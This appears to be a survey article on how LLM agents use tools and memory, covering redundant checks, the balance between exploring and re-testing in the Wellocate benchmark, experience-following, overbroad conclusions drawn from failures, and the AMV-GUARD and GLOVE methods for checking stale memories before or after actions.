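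Shi and colleagues also found the preference in the pretrained version of Qwen3.5-4B, before its developers trained it to follow instructions. The later training slightly reduced unnecessary calls, from 64 to 60 per cent of the cases that needed no tool. Rewards for correct answers therefore cannot have created the preference in this model, although Zeng and colleagues' training runs show that such rewards can make overuse worse.

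### Checking what the prompt already says

*Redundant Checks Before Action* (Yin, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the case of stored notes, because the answer is in the prompt. A DeepSeek model has to open a door in a simulation, and a register in the prompt lists which keys currently work. The model can open the door straight away or inspect a key first. According to the prompt, the state is fixed and an inspection only repeats the register, so inspecting a key, unlike checking an old note, cannot reveal anything new.

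The model inspected a key first in 14 of 48 sessions. In three of those, it had already named the right key in its reply. Yin then added a short, unrelated exchange before the task. In it, the user says that penguins are birds and the assistant replies "Understood." With this exchange added, the model inspected no keys in 48 sessions. It opened the door every time in both conditions, so a success rate would not have shown the difference.

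The order of the tools also mattered. In a version with two working keys, the model inspected a key first in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was listed first, but in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was listed first. For four of these sessions, Yin later asked the model twice to explain its first step. It cited caution or the register, and never mentioned the order of the tools.

An unnecessary check can also make a session fail. In another version, the model already had everything it needed, but in 12 of 48 sessions it tried to inspect both keys at once. This broke the rule of one call per reply and ended the session in failure.

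The experiment tested one model, with reasoning switched off and prompts in Chinese, and ran a few dozen sessions per condition. In several related versions with more doors, the model never inspected anything. Still, neither misjudged knowledge nor a general preference for calling tools explains why a remark about penguins stopped the checks. At least some unnecessary calls seem to depend on prompt details unrelated to the task.

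### Instruction files that add work

Programming agents often read a file of standing instructions, such as AGENTS.md, at the start of each session. The file is a simple kind of external memory that describes the code's layout, the commands to use and the project's conventions, so it might save the agent some exploring.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four combinations of programming agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2. The agents attempted 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such a file. With files written by an LLM, average success fell by 0.5 points on the popular projects and 2 points on the others, and costs rose by 20 and 23 per cent respectively. Both drops in success could be due to chance. Files written by developers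 raised success by 2.4 points, which could also be due to chance, and raised costs by up to 19 per cent.

Agents with a file searched and read more of the code and ran more tests than agents without one. They also followed its instructions, using the Python tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But descriptions of the code's layout didn't help them reach the relevant files in fewer steps.

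An agent that runs more tests because a file asks for them is following instructions, and the tests may have benefits that a success rate doesn't capture, so much of the extra work isn't overuse in SMART's sense. However, GPT-5.1 mini made plainly unnecessary calls. It ran several commands to find the instruction file and then read it, sometimes more than once, although its prompt already contained the full text.

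Newer agents may make fewer unnecessary tool calls. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17 tasks from three projects. The agents worked with no context file, with the file in the prompt, or with a set of reference pages they could open when needed. Success rates hardly differed, and Codex averaged 32 tool calls in all three conditions. But with so few tasks, the study would have failed to detect even a 30-point difference in success rates more than 40% of the time.

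In one project, stored instructions seemed to save work. The instruction file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the warning and 2.4 times with it, and its average time fell from 45 to 34 minutes. This result comes from at most five tasks, and Khatri found it only when looking for explanations afterwards, so it may not hold elsewhere. But the agent could learn from the warning, unlike from the layout descriptions, how long a call would take before making it.

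## Agents that explore too little or confirm too much

A note can also record a strategy that worked or a conclusion from earlier attempts, such as a method for cleaning data or a rule against combining two ingredients. Checking such a note helps less than checking a phone number. A method that scored well last month will probably pass the check by scoring well again, but the agent won't learn whether a better one exists. The bandit analogy fits this case well, because an agent can usually learn about an untried method only by trying it.

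### Sixty noisy measurements

Laboratories that develop proteins can use each measurement to test a new variant or to retest a promising one, in case its high reading was luck. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave language models this choice in Wellocate, a simulation where the researchers know every candidate's true value.

A candidate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20, which makes 160,000 candidates, and only the best 7 per cent work. The agent starts from one working candidate and orders four measurements in each of 15 rounds. The simulator rejects orders for candidates that don't work, and the agent has to replace them. About 15 per cent of the other orders fail at random. Each remaining order returns the candidate's true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 7.3 per cent of that value. At the end the agent names one candidate and is scored on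 its true value. The prompt lists every earlier order and reading, and the agent has no other memory and no tools.

The true values come from a generated table, which Karim and Keon call the grid, and from real measurements of two proteins, GB1 and PhoQ. They scrambled the letters of the proteins so that a model could not recall the answer from its training. The best candidate has a true value of 8.762 in all three datasets.

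Simple scripts had the same budget and noise. The guessing rule re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times each round and uses its other orders on untried candidates that differ from the best one by one letter. The model-guided rule estimates how much each letter adds at each position, orders the candidates with the highest predicted values, and re-tests its top candidates along the way. The table shows the true value of the final pick and the percentage of slots used to re-test candidates the agent had already ordered.

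| Agent | Pick, grid | Pick, GB1 | Pick, PhoQ | Re-tests, grid | Re-tests, GB1 | Re-tests, PhoQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 7.62 | 4.78 | 1.89 | 75% | 63% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.70 | 1.12 | 2.13 | 94% | 92% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 91% | 96% | 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7.67 | 6.36 | 2.37 | 44% | 19% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.69 | 4.90 | 1.72 | 14% | 11% | 15% |
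| Guessing rule | 7.87 | 6.09 | 2.05 | 24% | 1% | 1% |
| Model-guided rule | 7.93 | 5.61 | 1.89 | 38% | 23% | 25% |

Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used most of their budget to repeat tests. When Karim and Keon removed the measurement noise, so that repeating a test could add no information, these models still used between half and nearly all of their slots on re-tests, which were equivalent to unnecessary tool calls.

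Karim and Keon split the shortfall in each model's final pick into two parts. Exploration loss is the gap in value between the best candidate available and the best one the model measured. Selection loss is the gap between the best one it measured and the one it picked. On the grid, the three heavy re-testers had almost no selection loss, but their exploration losses were 0.94 to 1.04, compared with 0.67 for the guessing rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the guessing rule but had a selection loss of 0.38, compared with 0.23 for the rule, because it often picked a candidate it had measured only once.

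Every model did slightly worse than the guessing rule on the grid. The starting candidate was worth 6.87. The guessing rule improved on it by 1.00 and the models by 0.75 to 0.89. The guessing rule also had an advantage the models did not, because Karim and Keon waited until after the runs to choose the number of re-tests that gave it the best average pick. The gaps on GB1 are much larger, and choosing that one setting afterward is unlikely to explain them.

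### A list of untried candidates

Karim and Keon tried three aids on the models that re-tested heavily. The first was a running summary of all readings, in case the models were losing track of their results. The second was a description of how the grid works, in case they did not know where to search. Neither changed the share of re-tests by more than five percentage points. The third, a list of ten untried candidates called the Menu, cut that share sharply in all three models.

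The Menu lists candidates one letter away from the agent's three best, ranked by a simple model fitted to the agent's own readings. Without the Menu, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates, respectively, in a GB1 campaign of 60 measurements. Adding the Menu made their final picks score more than three units higher, which closed most of the gap to the guessing rule. On the grid, the Menu led the models to better candidates, but they chose less well among them.

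Karim and Keon conclude that these models re-test because they run out of candidates worth trying. Rejections probably contribute too, because the simulator rejects most new names the models propose but never rejects a candidate that has already given a reading. The Menu also ranks the candidates, which handles part of the choice for the model, so the gain may not come only from having more candidates to try.

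Models may need less help when the options have meaningful names. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) found that models could suggest good candidates from large sets of meaningful options, but did worse than a simple linear regression at exploiting results they already had. Wellocate's scrambled letters carry no meaning, so models can't use that strength there.

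The Menu made no detectable difference to the final pick of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already tried plenty of candidates. Karim and Keon also replayed the model's grid campaigns, replacing the last round of orders with re-tests of its leading candidates. This recovered at most about 23 per cent of the model's selection loss. By the last round, dozens of candidates had only a single reading, and four re-tests could cover only a few of them. Longer reasoning did not solve the problem either. The model sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens before one round of orders, yet its final pick had only a single reading in 78 per cent of grid campaigns.

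### Inferring errors from moves alone

Wellocate's designers can calculate both losses because they know every true value. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) look only at what an agent does. Their agent moves one cell at a time on a map it can only partly see. Some cells contain tasks, and a task may require the agent to complete others first. The agent wins when it completes the goal task.

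A task is ready when the agent knows the task's location and has completed all its prerequisites. At each step, the situation determines where a sensible agent could be heading and how a wasted move is counted.

| Situation | Sensible targets | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Cells not yet entered | Exploration error |
| The goal is ready | The goal | Exploitation error |
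| Other tasks are ready, no new cells remain | Those tasks | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready, new cells remain | Either | Both |

A move is an error if it neither reaches a target nor brings the agent closer to one. This test alone would miss an agent that moves back and forth between two targets, since every step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore add a score for the stretch of moves since the agent last made progress, *S* = *c* + *e* + *n*, where *c* is the number of closed loops in the path, *e* counts every use of the same link between cells after the second use, and *n* counts every visit to the same cell after the second visit. When there are several targets, a move that raises *S* is also an error.

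Suppose cells A, B and C form a corridor. The agent has entered all three but not the cells beyond either end, and no task is ready. It walks from A to C and back to A. It has used each link twice and visited no cell more than twice, so *S* is still 0. The fifth move, back to B, is its third use of the link between A and B and its third visit to B, so *S* rises to 2 and the move counts as an exploration error. Going on to C raises *S* to 3 and counts as another error. If the agent had gone from A into the new cell beyond it instead of returning to B, the move would have counted as progress and *S* would have stayed at 0. The measure doesn't count the first pointless trip along the corridor, so it probably undercounts errors.

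Across 13 models, exploration error strongly predicted success (*R*² = 0.947, with the error on a logarithmic scale), while exploitation error barely predicted it (*R*² = 0.006). This partly follows from the test's design, because an agent can't complete tasks it hasn't found. Models with the same success rate also behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but in the second half of an episode Opus tended to head straight for its target through known cells, while Gemini kept entering new ones.

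Park and colleagues also gave two models an organised summary of what they had already seen. Success rose from 63.0 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 51.9 to 88.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and both kinds of error fell. Karim and Keon's summary of readings had almost no effect, possibly because it listed only candidates the agent had already measured. Park and colleagues' map summary also listed cells the agent could reach but had not entered, much as the Menu lists untried candidates.

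### Short scripts that explore better

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, built three search tasks with traps, which are mediocre solutions that are easy to find early:

- In HillSearch, the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with many moderate peaks and a single high, narrow one.
- In TreeSearch, it follows branches whose rewards may rise quickly and then level off, or start low and keep rising.
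- In MaxSatSearch, it sets true-or-false switches to satisfy hidden conditions, one of which counts many times over.

The scripts compared with the models are only a few lines long. In HillSearch, the script uses 80 per cent of its queries on points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point so far. In MaxSatSearch, it tries random settings for half the budget, then changes one switch at a time in the best setting it has found.

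No model beat the scripts on any task. With the smallest budget, GPT-5 reached 0.85 of the maximum reward in HillSearch (0.94 for the scripts), 0.58 in TreeSearch (0.94) and 0.68 in MaxSatSearch (0.77). A larger budget did not always help, and GPT-5's HillSearch score fell to 0.72 when it had 48 queries instead of 36. These scores come from one instance of each task, but tests on 50 instances showed the same overall pattern. The researchers designed both the traps and the scripts, so the scripts may suit these tasks unusually well. All the models predate 2026.

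Splitting the budget among several separate attempts and keeping the best result improved the models' scores. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that this can't beat the best possible single attempt on these tasks, so the models must have been using their single attempts badly. Separate attempts probably helped because each one started without the history that led the previous one into a trap. Regularly replacing the history with a short summary also helped.

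More exploration does not always help, however. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), models explored an environment before they knew the task, and another agent then used their findings. When the exploration was shallow or repetitive, that agent could do worse than with no exploration.

### Copying similar past work

An agent with memory can carry an early commitment from one task to the next. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents with retrieval memories. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. Most tests used GPT-4o-mini. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. The researchers call this experience-following.

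This correlation alone does not prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. Xiong, Lin and colleagues ran a more convincing test on the driving agent, retrieving the same past cases but replacing the agent's stored outputs with correct ones. The agent did better with the corrected cases than with its own outputs. When it stored all its work, or let an LLM decide what to store, this gap widened over time, as the agent copied errors and saved the copies for later tasks.

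Agents that saved all their work did worse than agents that kept only the initial set of correct examples. Success fell from 40.5 to 32.5 per cent for the driving agent and from 16.9 to 13.0 per cent for the health-records agent. When the agents saved only work that matched the known correct answer, success rose to 50.9 and 38.9 per cent, but deployed agents rarely have such an answer to compare with. According to the version published in 2026, even correct work can be a poor example if it gives little or misleading guidance for tasks that look similar.

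An agent that follows the most similar past case in its memory will also tend to repeat a method that works but isn't the best available. Correctness filters would keep that method in memory because it works, and each success adds another example of it.

### One failure that rules out a whole method

A memory of failures can also narrow the search. In *CALIMEM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent looks for the best way to select training data for another model. It proposes a selection rule, trains the model, sees the score and tries again, up to 15 times. Its memory holds the rules it tried and their scores (evidence) and what it concluded from them (claims).

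In one task, the model learns to label types of pancreas cell. The agent keeps only examples with confident labels, then adds rebalancing, which evens out the number of examples of each type. The score drops from 0.860 to 0.853. An agent with ordinary memory records that rebalancing does not help and never tries it again. The recorded score is accurate, but the conclusion extends to every other filter and setting, none of which the agent has tested. Checking whether the score is still correct would not reveal this problem.

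CALIMEM makes the agent predict the score before each trial and record which claims the prediction rests on and what result would count against them. Suppose the agent expects rebalancing to add 0.010 and so predicts 0.870. The result is 0.007 below the previous best, so the agent drops the rule. It is also 0.017 below the prediction, so the agent must explain what it had misunderstood. It narrows its claim to say that rebalancing failed when combined with the confidence filter, so it can still try rebalancing without the filter. Li, Li and colleagues adapted this part of the example from a different run, so it illustrates the method and is not a direct comparison.

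The full system beat a basic agent without this memory in 29 of 30 comparisons on biological data and all 18 on language-model training. In the paper's plotted runs with Claude Opus 4.8, the full system passed the basic agent's final score within five trials. A separate test on two biological tasks measured what each part added.

| Change from the basic agent | Protein variants | Combining cell data |
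|---|---|---|
| Memory only | +0.44 | +1.71 |
| Prediction only | −0.09 | +0.54 |
| Memory and prediction | +0.98 | +3.36 |

Memory helped even though it contained overbroad claims. Adding predictions helped by about the same amount again, but only when the agent could save what it learned from them. Each score comes from a single training run, so the drop of 0.007 could be chance. If it is, rebalancing did not fail, even with the filter. A prediction can't settle this, but repeating the trial with a different random seed might.

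### How people and agents vary their play

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with college students on 20 text games whose rules players must discover. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Players attempt each game five or ten times.

In games that stayed the same between attempts, the researchers measured how much of one attempt's sequence of actions reappeared in the next. This similarity averaged 0.54 for the three best people in each game and 0.66 for agents running on Claude Opus 5. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33 per cent), and agents did so in 52 of 238 (22 per cent).

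This is weak evidence that people in general explore more. The comparison uses people chosen for their high peak scores but includes all the agents' runs, and with only 39 human cases, the difference in recovery could be due to chance. One of the six agent setups kept nothing between attempts, so some of the repetition must come from the model rather than its memory. The average participant's peak score was 43.6, well below the 81.8 that Opus 5 reached in Claude Code, although the best person in each game averaged 84.3. People also sometimes stopped exploring. In a game about predicting a machine's behaviour, the two highest-scoring players made 40 and 17 tests on their first attempt and none on their last.

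The game logs contain another case like the rebalancing example, this one from GemForge, where players fuse gems to make more valuable ones. An agent that rewrites its own instructions after each attempt tried to fuse jade with opal and got slag. Its later instructions banned all fusions of gems at that level and the next, including ones the agent had never tried. Its score had levelled off before the ban, so the ban did not cause the plateau, but it made further improvement harder.

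Keeping complete records instead of conclusions would preserve the evidence needed to overturn such a ban. With the model Kimi K3, complete records matched or beat every method that condensed them on all four of the benchmark's measures. But with Opus 5, two condensing methods reached higher peak and average scores than complete records did.

### Why one correction does not suit every agent

DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro err in opposite directions, so an instruction to re-test less would probably have helped DeepSeek in Wellocate but made Gemini's choices on the grid worse. These tendencies may persist across tasks, since Gemini 3.1 Pro also favoured new options on Park and colleagues' maps, while a Claude Opus model favoured familiar options in both studies.

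The right correction depends on the task, even for a single model. Gemini 3.1 Pro used between 11 and 15 per cent of its slots for re-tests on all three sets of candidates. The guessing rule did best with about 24 per cent on the grid and about 1 per cent on the proteins, so Gemini re-tested too little on the grid and more than necessary on the other two sets. GPT-6.1 Sol re-tested less on the proteins than on the grid, but still more than the guessing rule did.

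The best amount of re-testing varies because a single reading ranks some candidates reliably and others hardly at all. The ten best candidates on the grid lie within a range of 0.32 noise standard deviations, compared with 2.95 on GB1 and 6.80 on PhoQ. When Karim and Keon increased the noise, re-testing began to help at about four times the normal noise level on PhoQ and about eight times on GB1.

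The same change to a task can also lower one model's exploration error and raise another's. Park and colleagues replaced the meaningless task names on their maps with steps in cooking pasta. GPT-4.1's exploration error fell from 0.284 to 0.177, and its success rate rose from 15 to 45 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's exploration error rose from 0.181 to 0.241, and its success rate stayed at 25 per cent. Each figure comes from only 20 episodes.

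The effect of memory also depends on the agent's design. *Demystify the Role of Memory in Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory of past debugging in two kinds of programming agent. The memory helped an agent that improves one solution step by step, because the agent stopped repeating mistakes. In an agent that explores many solutions in parallel, it made the work more stable but narrowed the search, which could lead to a worse final result.

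A developer would therefore have to measure how a particular agent divides its effort between exploring and confirming on the intended kind of task before deciding which to encourage. Training on the task may not remove that need. Karim and Keon trained a small program on generated grids, and it made better final picks than all five language models with the same budget. But it almost never re-tested, so it had learned to search well without learning when a second measurement is worthwhile.

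## A gate that decides which memories to check before an action: AMV-GUARD

In StaleWorld, the software checked every stored note before using it, whether the agent was answering a question about a song or sending money. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) that the need to check a note depends on the action as well as the note itself. They built AMV-GUARD (AMV stands for action-conditioned memory verification), a gate that estimates what could go wrong with a proposed action and then allows it, orders a check or abstains.

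### The same address for two shipments

Suppose a user gave an agent a shipping address 60 days ago. Nothing has contradicted it since, and the agent's recorded confidence in it is 0.72. The agent can use the address unchecked to send printed documents, because checking would be more trouble than occasionally losing an envelope. Before sending a valuable item, it should confirm the address, and abstain if it can't. A score based only on the memory's age, source and confidence would be the same for both shipments.

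Gu (2026) argues in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* that trust should be "a runtime decision, not a property of the stored item", because stored notes can go out of date. For example, a note about where a program's data loader is goes stale when somebody reorganises the code. Gu recommends that the agent treat a retrieved note as a hypothesis, and that the software rank a note lower the longer it has gone unchecked.

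One objection is that stronger models will learn to handle this without a separate mechanism. Gu replies that they may make such errors rarer, but that somebody still has to control what an agent may do and trace what went wrong. Gu reports no experiment on this. A stronger model could learn when a check is worthwhile, but it would still need the check to detect a change it hadn't been told about.

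### What a check is worth

Wang and colleagues use value of information, an idea from decision theory. The value of a piece of information is how much it lowers the expected loss of the best decision. If the agent would do the same thing whatever the check found, the check has no value, however much uncertainty it removes.

Suppose the address has a 0.2 chance of being wrong, and a check gives the right result 90 per cent of the time. The penalty is 0.1 for checking and 1 for abstaining. Of 100 such addresses, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The check confirms 72 right ones and 2 wrong ones, and rejects 8 right ones and 18 wrong ones. The chance that the address is wrong therefore falls to 2/74, or 0.027, after a confirmation and rises to 18/26, or 0.69, after a rejection.

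Let *L* be the loss from sending the item to a wrong address.

- Proceeding without a check costs 0.2*L* on average.
- Abstaining costs 1.
- Checking, then proceeding after a confirmation and abstaining after a rejection, costs 0.1 for the check, 0.02*L* for the 2 in 100 cases where the check confirms a wrong address, and 0.26 for the 26 in 100 cases where the agent abstains. The total is 0.36 + 0.02*L*.

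Proceeding has a lower expected cost than checking when 0.2*L* is less than 0.36 + 0.02*L*, that is, when *L* is below 2. Checking has a lower expected cost than abstaining when *L* is below 32. The agent should therefore proceed below a loss of 2, check between 2 and 32, and abstain above 32. The table shows the expected costs for four shipments, assuming that after a check the agent takes the option that then has the lowest expected cost.

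| Loss if the address is wrong | Proceed | Check first | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 10.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

With a loss of 1, the agent would send the documents even after a rejection, because the expected loss of 0.69 is still less than the penalty for abstaining. With a loss of 50, it would abstain even after a confirmation, because the expected loss would be 50 × 0.027, or 1.35. In both cases the check adds a penalty of 0.1 without changing the agent's decision.

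A check helps only because the agent can change its mind after a rejection. Wang and colleagues show that scoring a check by how much it lowers the expected loss of the proposed action never gives a positive score. For example, with a loss of 10, sending the parcel has an expected loss of 2 before the check. Afterwards, the expected loss is 0.27 in the 74 per cent of cases with a confirmation and 6.92 in the 26 per cent with a rejection, which still averages 2.

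Wang and colleagues prove that the same order of decisions holds for any single check of this kind, although the middle range disappears if the check's cost is too high. The upper limit exists because the check is imperfect. With a perfect check at the same cost, the agent should check whenever the loss is above 1.5 and use a confirmed address however large the loss. The model leaves out re-solving the task, the alternative to reuse in the earlier cost comparison. An agent that can easily find the right address another way has less reason to abstain.

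### From a proposed action to a decision

AMV-GUARD examines only actions that change something, such as sending a message, and lets read operations through. For each action it examines, it first lists the premises, which are the facts that must hold for the action to be correct and allowed. Sending a text message, for instance, requires that the stored number still belongs to the contact and that the phone has cellular service. A language model proposes premises from the plan and the retrieved notes, and hand-written rules add those that follow from the tool's public description. A filter learned in training then removes proposals that have repeatedly proved irrelevant.

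The gate next uses a statistical model to estimate how likely each supporting note is to be wrong, based on the note's age and source, the number of records that support or contradict it, and its recorded confidence. The researchers fitted the model to training cases where they knew the answer, then adjusted its output so that, ideally, about 30 per cent of notes with an estimate of 0.3, for example, are wrong. The gate combines these estimates with the losses from different failures, such as sending a message to the wrong recipient.

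It then calculates the value of every check within its budget and runs the one with the highest value, if that value is positive. After each result, it updates its estimates with Bayes' rule, as in the 0.027 and 0.69 calculations above, and recalculates the values.

If no single check is worthwhile, the gate considers pairs of checks. For example, sending a text message may be too risky until the agent has confirmed both the number and the cellular service, so neither check alone can change the decision. On development data, considering pairs raised the share of safe actions that went ahead from 17 to 100 per cent, while the average cost of checking rose from 0.059 to 1.213.

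When no further check is worthwhile, the gate either lets the action proceed or abstains. If a required premise is at least 95 per cent likely to be false, the gate instead returns the evidence to the agent, which can replan. The agent may find that the task is already done or propose a new action, which goes through the gate again.

The gate is stricter than the simple model. In the main experiment, it lets an action proceed only if the expected loss is at most 0.5 and the chance of a loss greater than 0.5 is at most 5 per cent. For the example address, it would skip the check only for losses up to 0.5 and abstain for losses above 18.5 instead of 32.

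### Results on simulated phone tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the gate on ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tools that includes messaging and phone settings. After the agent built up memories in one session, the researchers secretly changed the simulated phone. In some cases, they changed only things that didn't matter. They let the agent work from memory until it proposed its first consequential action, then gave that same action to every policy. They ran 640 cases, each with three random seeds for the results of the checks.

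The static version of the gate has the same premises, estimates and checks as AMV-GUARD but decides in advance which checks to run. EnvProbe and CTA adapt two earlier methods. Coverage is the share of cases in which an approved action went ahead, including after replanning. Coverage and the gate's harm rate are percentages of the 600 cases in which the agent's original action made sense, and raw harm and task success are percentages of all 640.

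| Policy | Harmful passes at the gate | Raw harm | Coverage | Task success | Cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.67 | 68.75 | 100.00 | 68.23 | 0 |
| Check everything | 23.67 | 28.02 | 62.67 | 74.58 | 1.976 |
| EnvProbe | 49.00 | 52.19 | 87.00 | 74.48 | 2.018 |
| CTA | 63.61 | 65.89 | 96.89 | 67.71 | 0.123 |
| Static version | 0.00 | 6.82 | 38.83 | 72.34 | 1.843 |
| AMV-GUARD | 0.00 | 7.03 | 44.17 | 73.91 | 1.219 |

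AMV-GUARD spent 33.9 per cent less on checks than the static version, and neither let a harmful original action through. The lack of harmful passes is therefore due to what the two versions share, and choosing each check based on the result of the last mainly reduces spending. In a harder set of 2,000 constructed cases, with more premises and less reliable checks, a simpler adaptive version spent slightly more than the static one (4.007 against 3.750) but completed more actions safely (81.5 against 77.4 per cent).

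Two thirds of the original actions would have been harmful, which helps explain the low coverage of 44.17 per cent. The gate allowed every safe original action, and the rest of the coverage came from new actions after replanning. In 31.83 per cent of cases the agent finished without any approved action, for example because it found the task already done, and in 24 per cent the gate abstained. As in StaleWorld's changed arm, notes go out of date far more often here than they probably would in ordinary use.

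These policies differ little in task success. Without a gate, the agent succeeded in 68.23 per cent of episodes and did harm in 68.75 per cent, so at least 37 per cent of episodes must have been both successful and harmful. Success rates can therefore miss harm, as they did with the misdirected payments in StaleWorld.

A harm rate alone can mislead too, because a gate that blocks every action has a harm rate of zero. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks, avoids this by scoring agents on both acting and abstaining. In 97 of the pairs, the reason to abstain appears only after the agent starts using its tools, so the agent cannot decide from the request alone.

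### Why the two harm figures differ

The 0 per cent figure covers only the agent's original actions and excludes 40 cases in which the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong action. Checking a phone number doesn't help if the agent was never supposed to send the message. The raw harm rate, which includes every harmful action in all 640 episodes, is 7.03 per cent, or 45 episodes. At least five of these must therefore fall outside the 40 excluded cases. The harm in them may come from actions that the agent proposed after replanning, which the 0 per cent figure also leaves out.

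Raw harm is the more useful figure for deciding whether to deploy an agent, and it depends heavily on the model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the gate again let no harmful original action through, but raw harm was 15.78 per cent. Task success was 70.16 per cent with the gate and 77.19 per cent without it.

The policy that checks everything let harm through because it proceeded without assessing whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It ran the available checks, starting with those that used the least budget, until it had none left or the budget ran out. It then abstained only if a premise was unknown or had no check, even though some checks in the test were only 70 per cent reliable. A policy that checked everything and then applied AMV-GUARD's limits on risk would probably have let much less harm through, so the gap of 23.67 points overstates the benefit of choosing checks selectively.

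EnvProbe, from *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026), ranks an agent's beliefs by their importance to the task, their connection to the next action, the time since the last check and the agent's own uncertainty, and checks the highest-ranked one. In the ToolSandbox adaptation it never abstained, which helps explain its harm rate. Song and Cai also found that more accurate beliefs don't always mean better results. When they left the agent's uncertainty out of the ranking, the share of correct beliefs at the end of a set of tool tasks rose from 43.1 to 48.8 per cent, but task success fell from 20.5 to 8.2 per cent. Each check takes a step that the agent could have used for the task.

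CTA (*Calibrate-Then-Act*, 2026) gives the model an estimate of its uncertainty and lets it reason about whether further exploration is worthwhile. The adapted version rarely checked anything on ToolSandbox. Wang and colleagues built both adaptations, so these scores may not reflect how the original methods perform in the settings they were designed for.

### How the size of the loss changes the decision

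In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the size of the loss while keeping the action and the notes the same. AMV-GUARD triggered checks in 0 per cent of low-loss cases, 15.8 per cent of medium-loss cases and 62.8 per cent of high-loss cases. In the high-loss cases it let no harmful actions through, while a version that ignored the size of the loss let them through 64.2 per cent of the time.

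At medium loss, though, AMV-GUARD's rate was also 64.2 per cent, presumably because the expected loss stayed within its limits. A gate like this allows some harm by design, so whoever sets the losses and limits decides how much.

### The transfer to AppWorld

Wang and colleagues also tried the gate on 100 tasks in AppWorld, the simulator that StaleWorld uses. They ran each task once with valid notes and once with stale ones. They transferred only the part of the gate that weighs the value of a check. Every action had one combined premise and one combined check, so the test doesn't measure how well the gate finds premises or chooses between checks.

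| Policy | Harmful passes at the gate | Raw harm | Safe actions allowed | Task success | Cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 18.95 | 19.50 | 100.00 | 35.50 | 0 |
| Check everything | 6.32 | 8.50 | 54.74 | 11.00 | 5.600 |
| Static version | 8.42 | 10.50 | 72.63 | 30.50 | 2.655 |
| AMV-GUARD | 7.89 | 10.00 | 70.53 | 28.00 | 2.090 |

The gate reduced raw harm by about half compared with always proceeding, but it blocked almost three in ten safe actions, and task success fell by 7.5 points. It used 21.3 per cent fewer resources on checks than the static version. It also did slightly worse on safe actions and task success, but with only 100 tasks, these two differences could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval for task success runs from 20.5 to 36.5 with AMV-GUARD and from 22.0 to 39.0 with the static version.

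### Checking after a surprise: GLOVE

AMV-GUARD checks for stale memories before an action, while *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) describes a system that checks afterwards. Each memory in GLOVE records a situation, an action and the outcome. If the agent repeats an action in the same situation and gets an outcome that is unlikely given its records, GLOVE treats this as a sign that the world may have changed. It then repeats the action several times if it can, and replaces the old records with the new outcomes.

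In one test, an agent running on GPT-4o bought items in a simulated online shop. Clicking the purchase button opened an advertising page, where only one button led back to the purchase. After the agent learned the right button, the researchers twice changed which button was correct. With a plain retrieval memory, success fell from 85 per cent to 0 after each change. With GLOVE, it stayed at 85 per cent after the first change and rose to 95 per cent after the second, over 20 attempts each time.

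Yin and Du also identify what they call a self-confirming exploration deadlock in FrozenLake, a game in which the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. After the first change, moving down from a certain square led into a hole, and the agent recorded this. The second change made the move safe again, but an agent whose memory kept only the latest outcome never tried it in 381 moves. It failed all 20 attempts, whereas the agent with GLOVE succeeded in 15. Overwriting old values couldn't help because the agent avoided the only action that would have produced a new value.

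Yin and Du ran part of this experiment ten times. After the first change, an agent with MemoryBank, a memory that gradually forgets old records, averaged 65.5 per cent success with a standard deviation of 30.8 points. With GLOVE added, it scored 80 per cent in all ten runs. After the second change, GLOVE raised average success from 18.5 to 75 per cent. This suggests that correcting memories can make results steadier, at least in one small game whose rules have no randomness.

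In the shop, GLOVE added almost no interactions before the environment changed, but many afterwards. Adding it to MemoryBank raised interactions from 116 to 118 before any change, from 128 to 254 after the first change, and from 136 to 419 after the second. GLOVE can also lower success when the change is mild. With Grok-3, one agent's success rate in FrozenLake after the first change was 95 per cent without GLOVE and 70 per cent with it.

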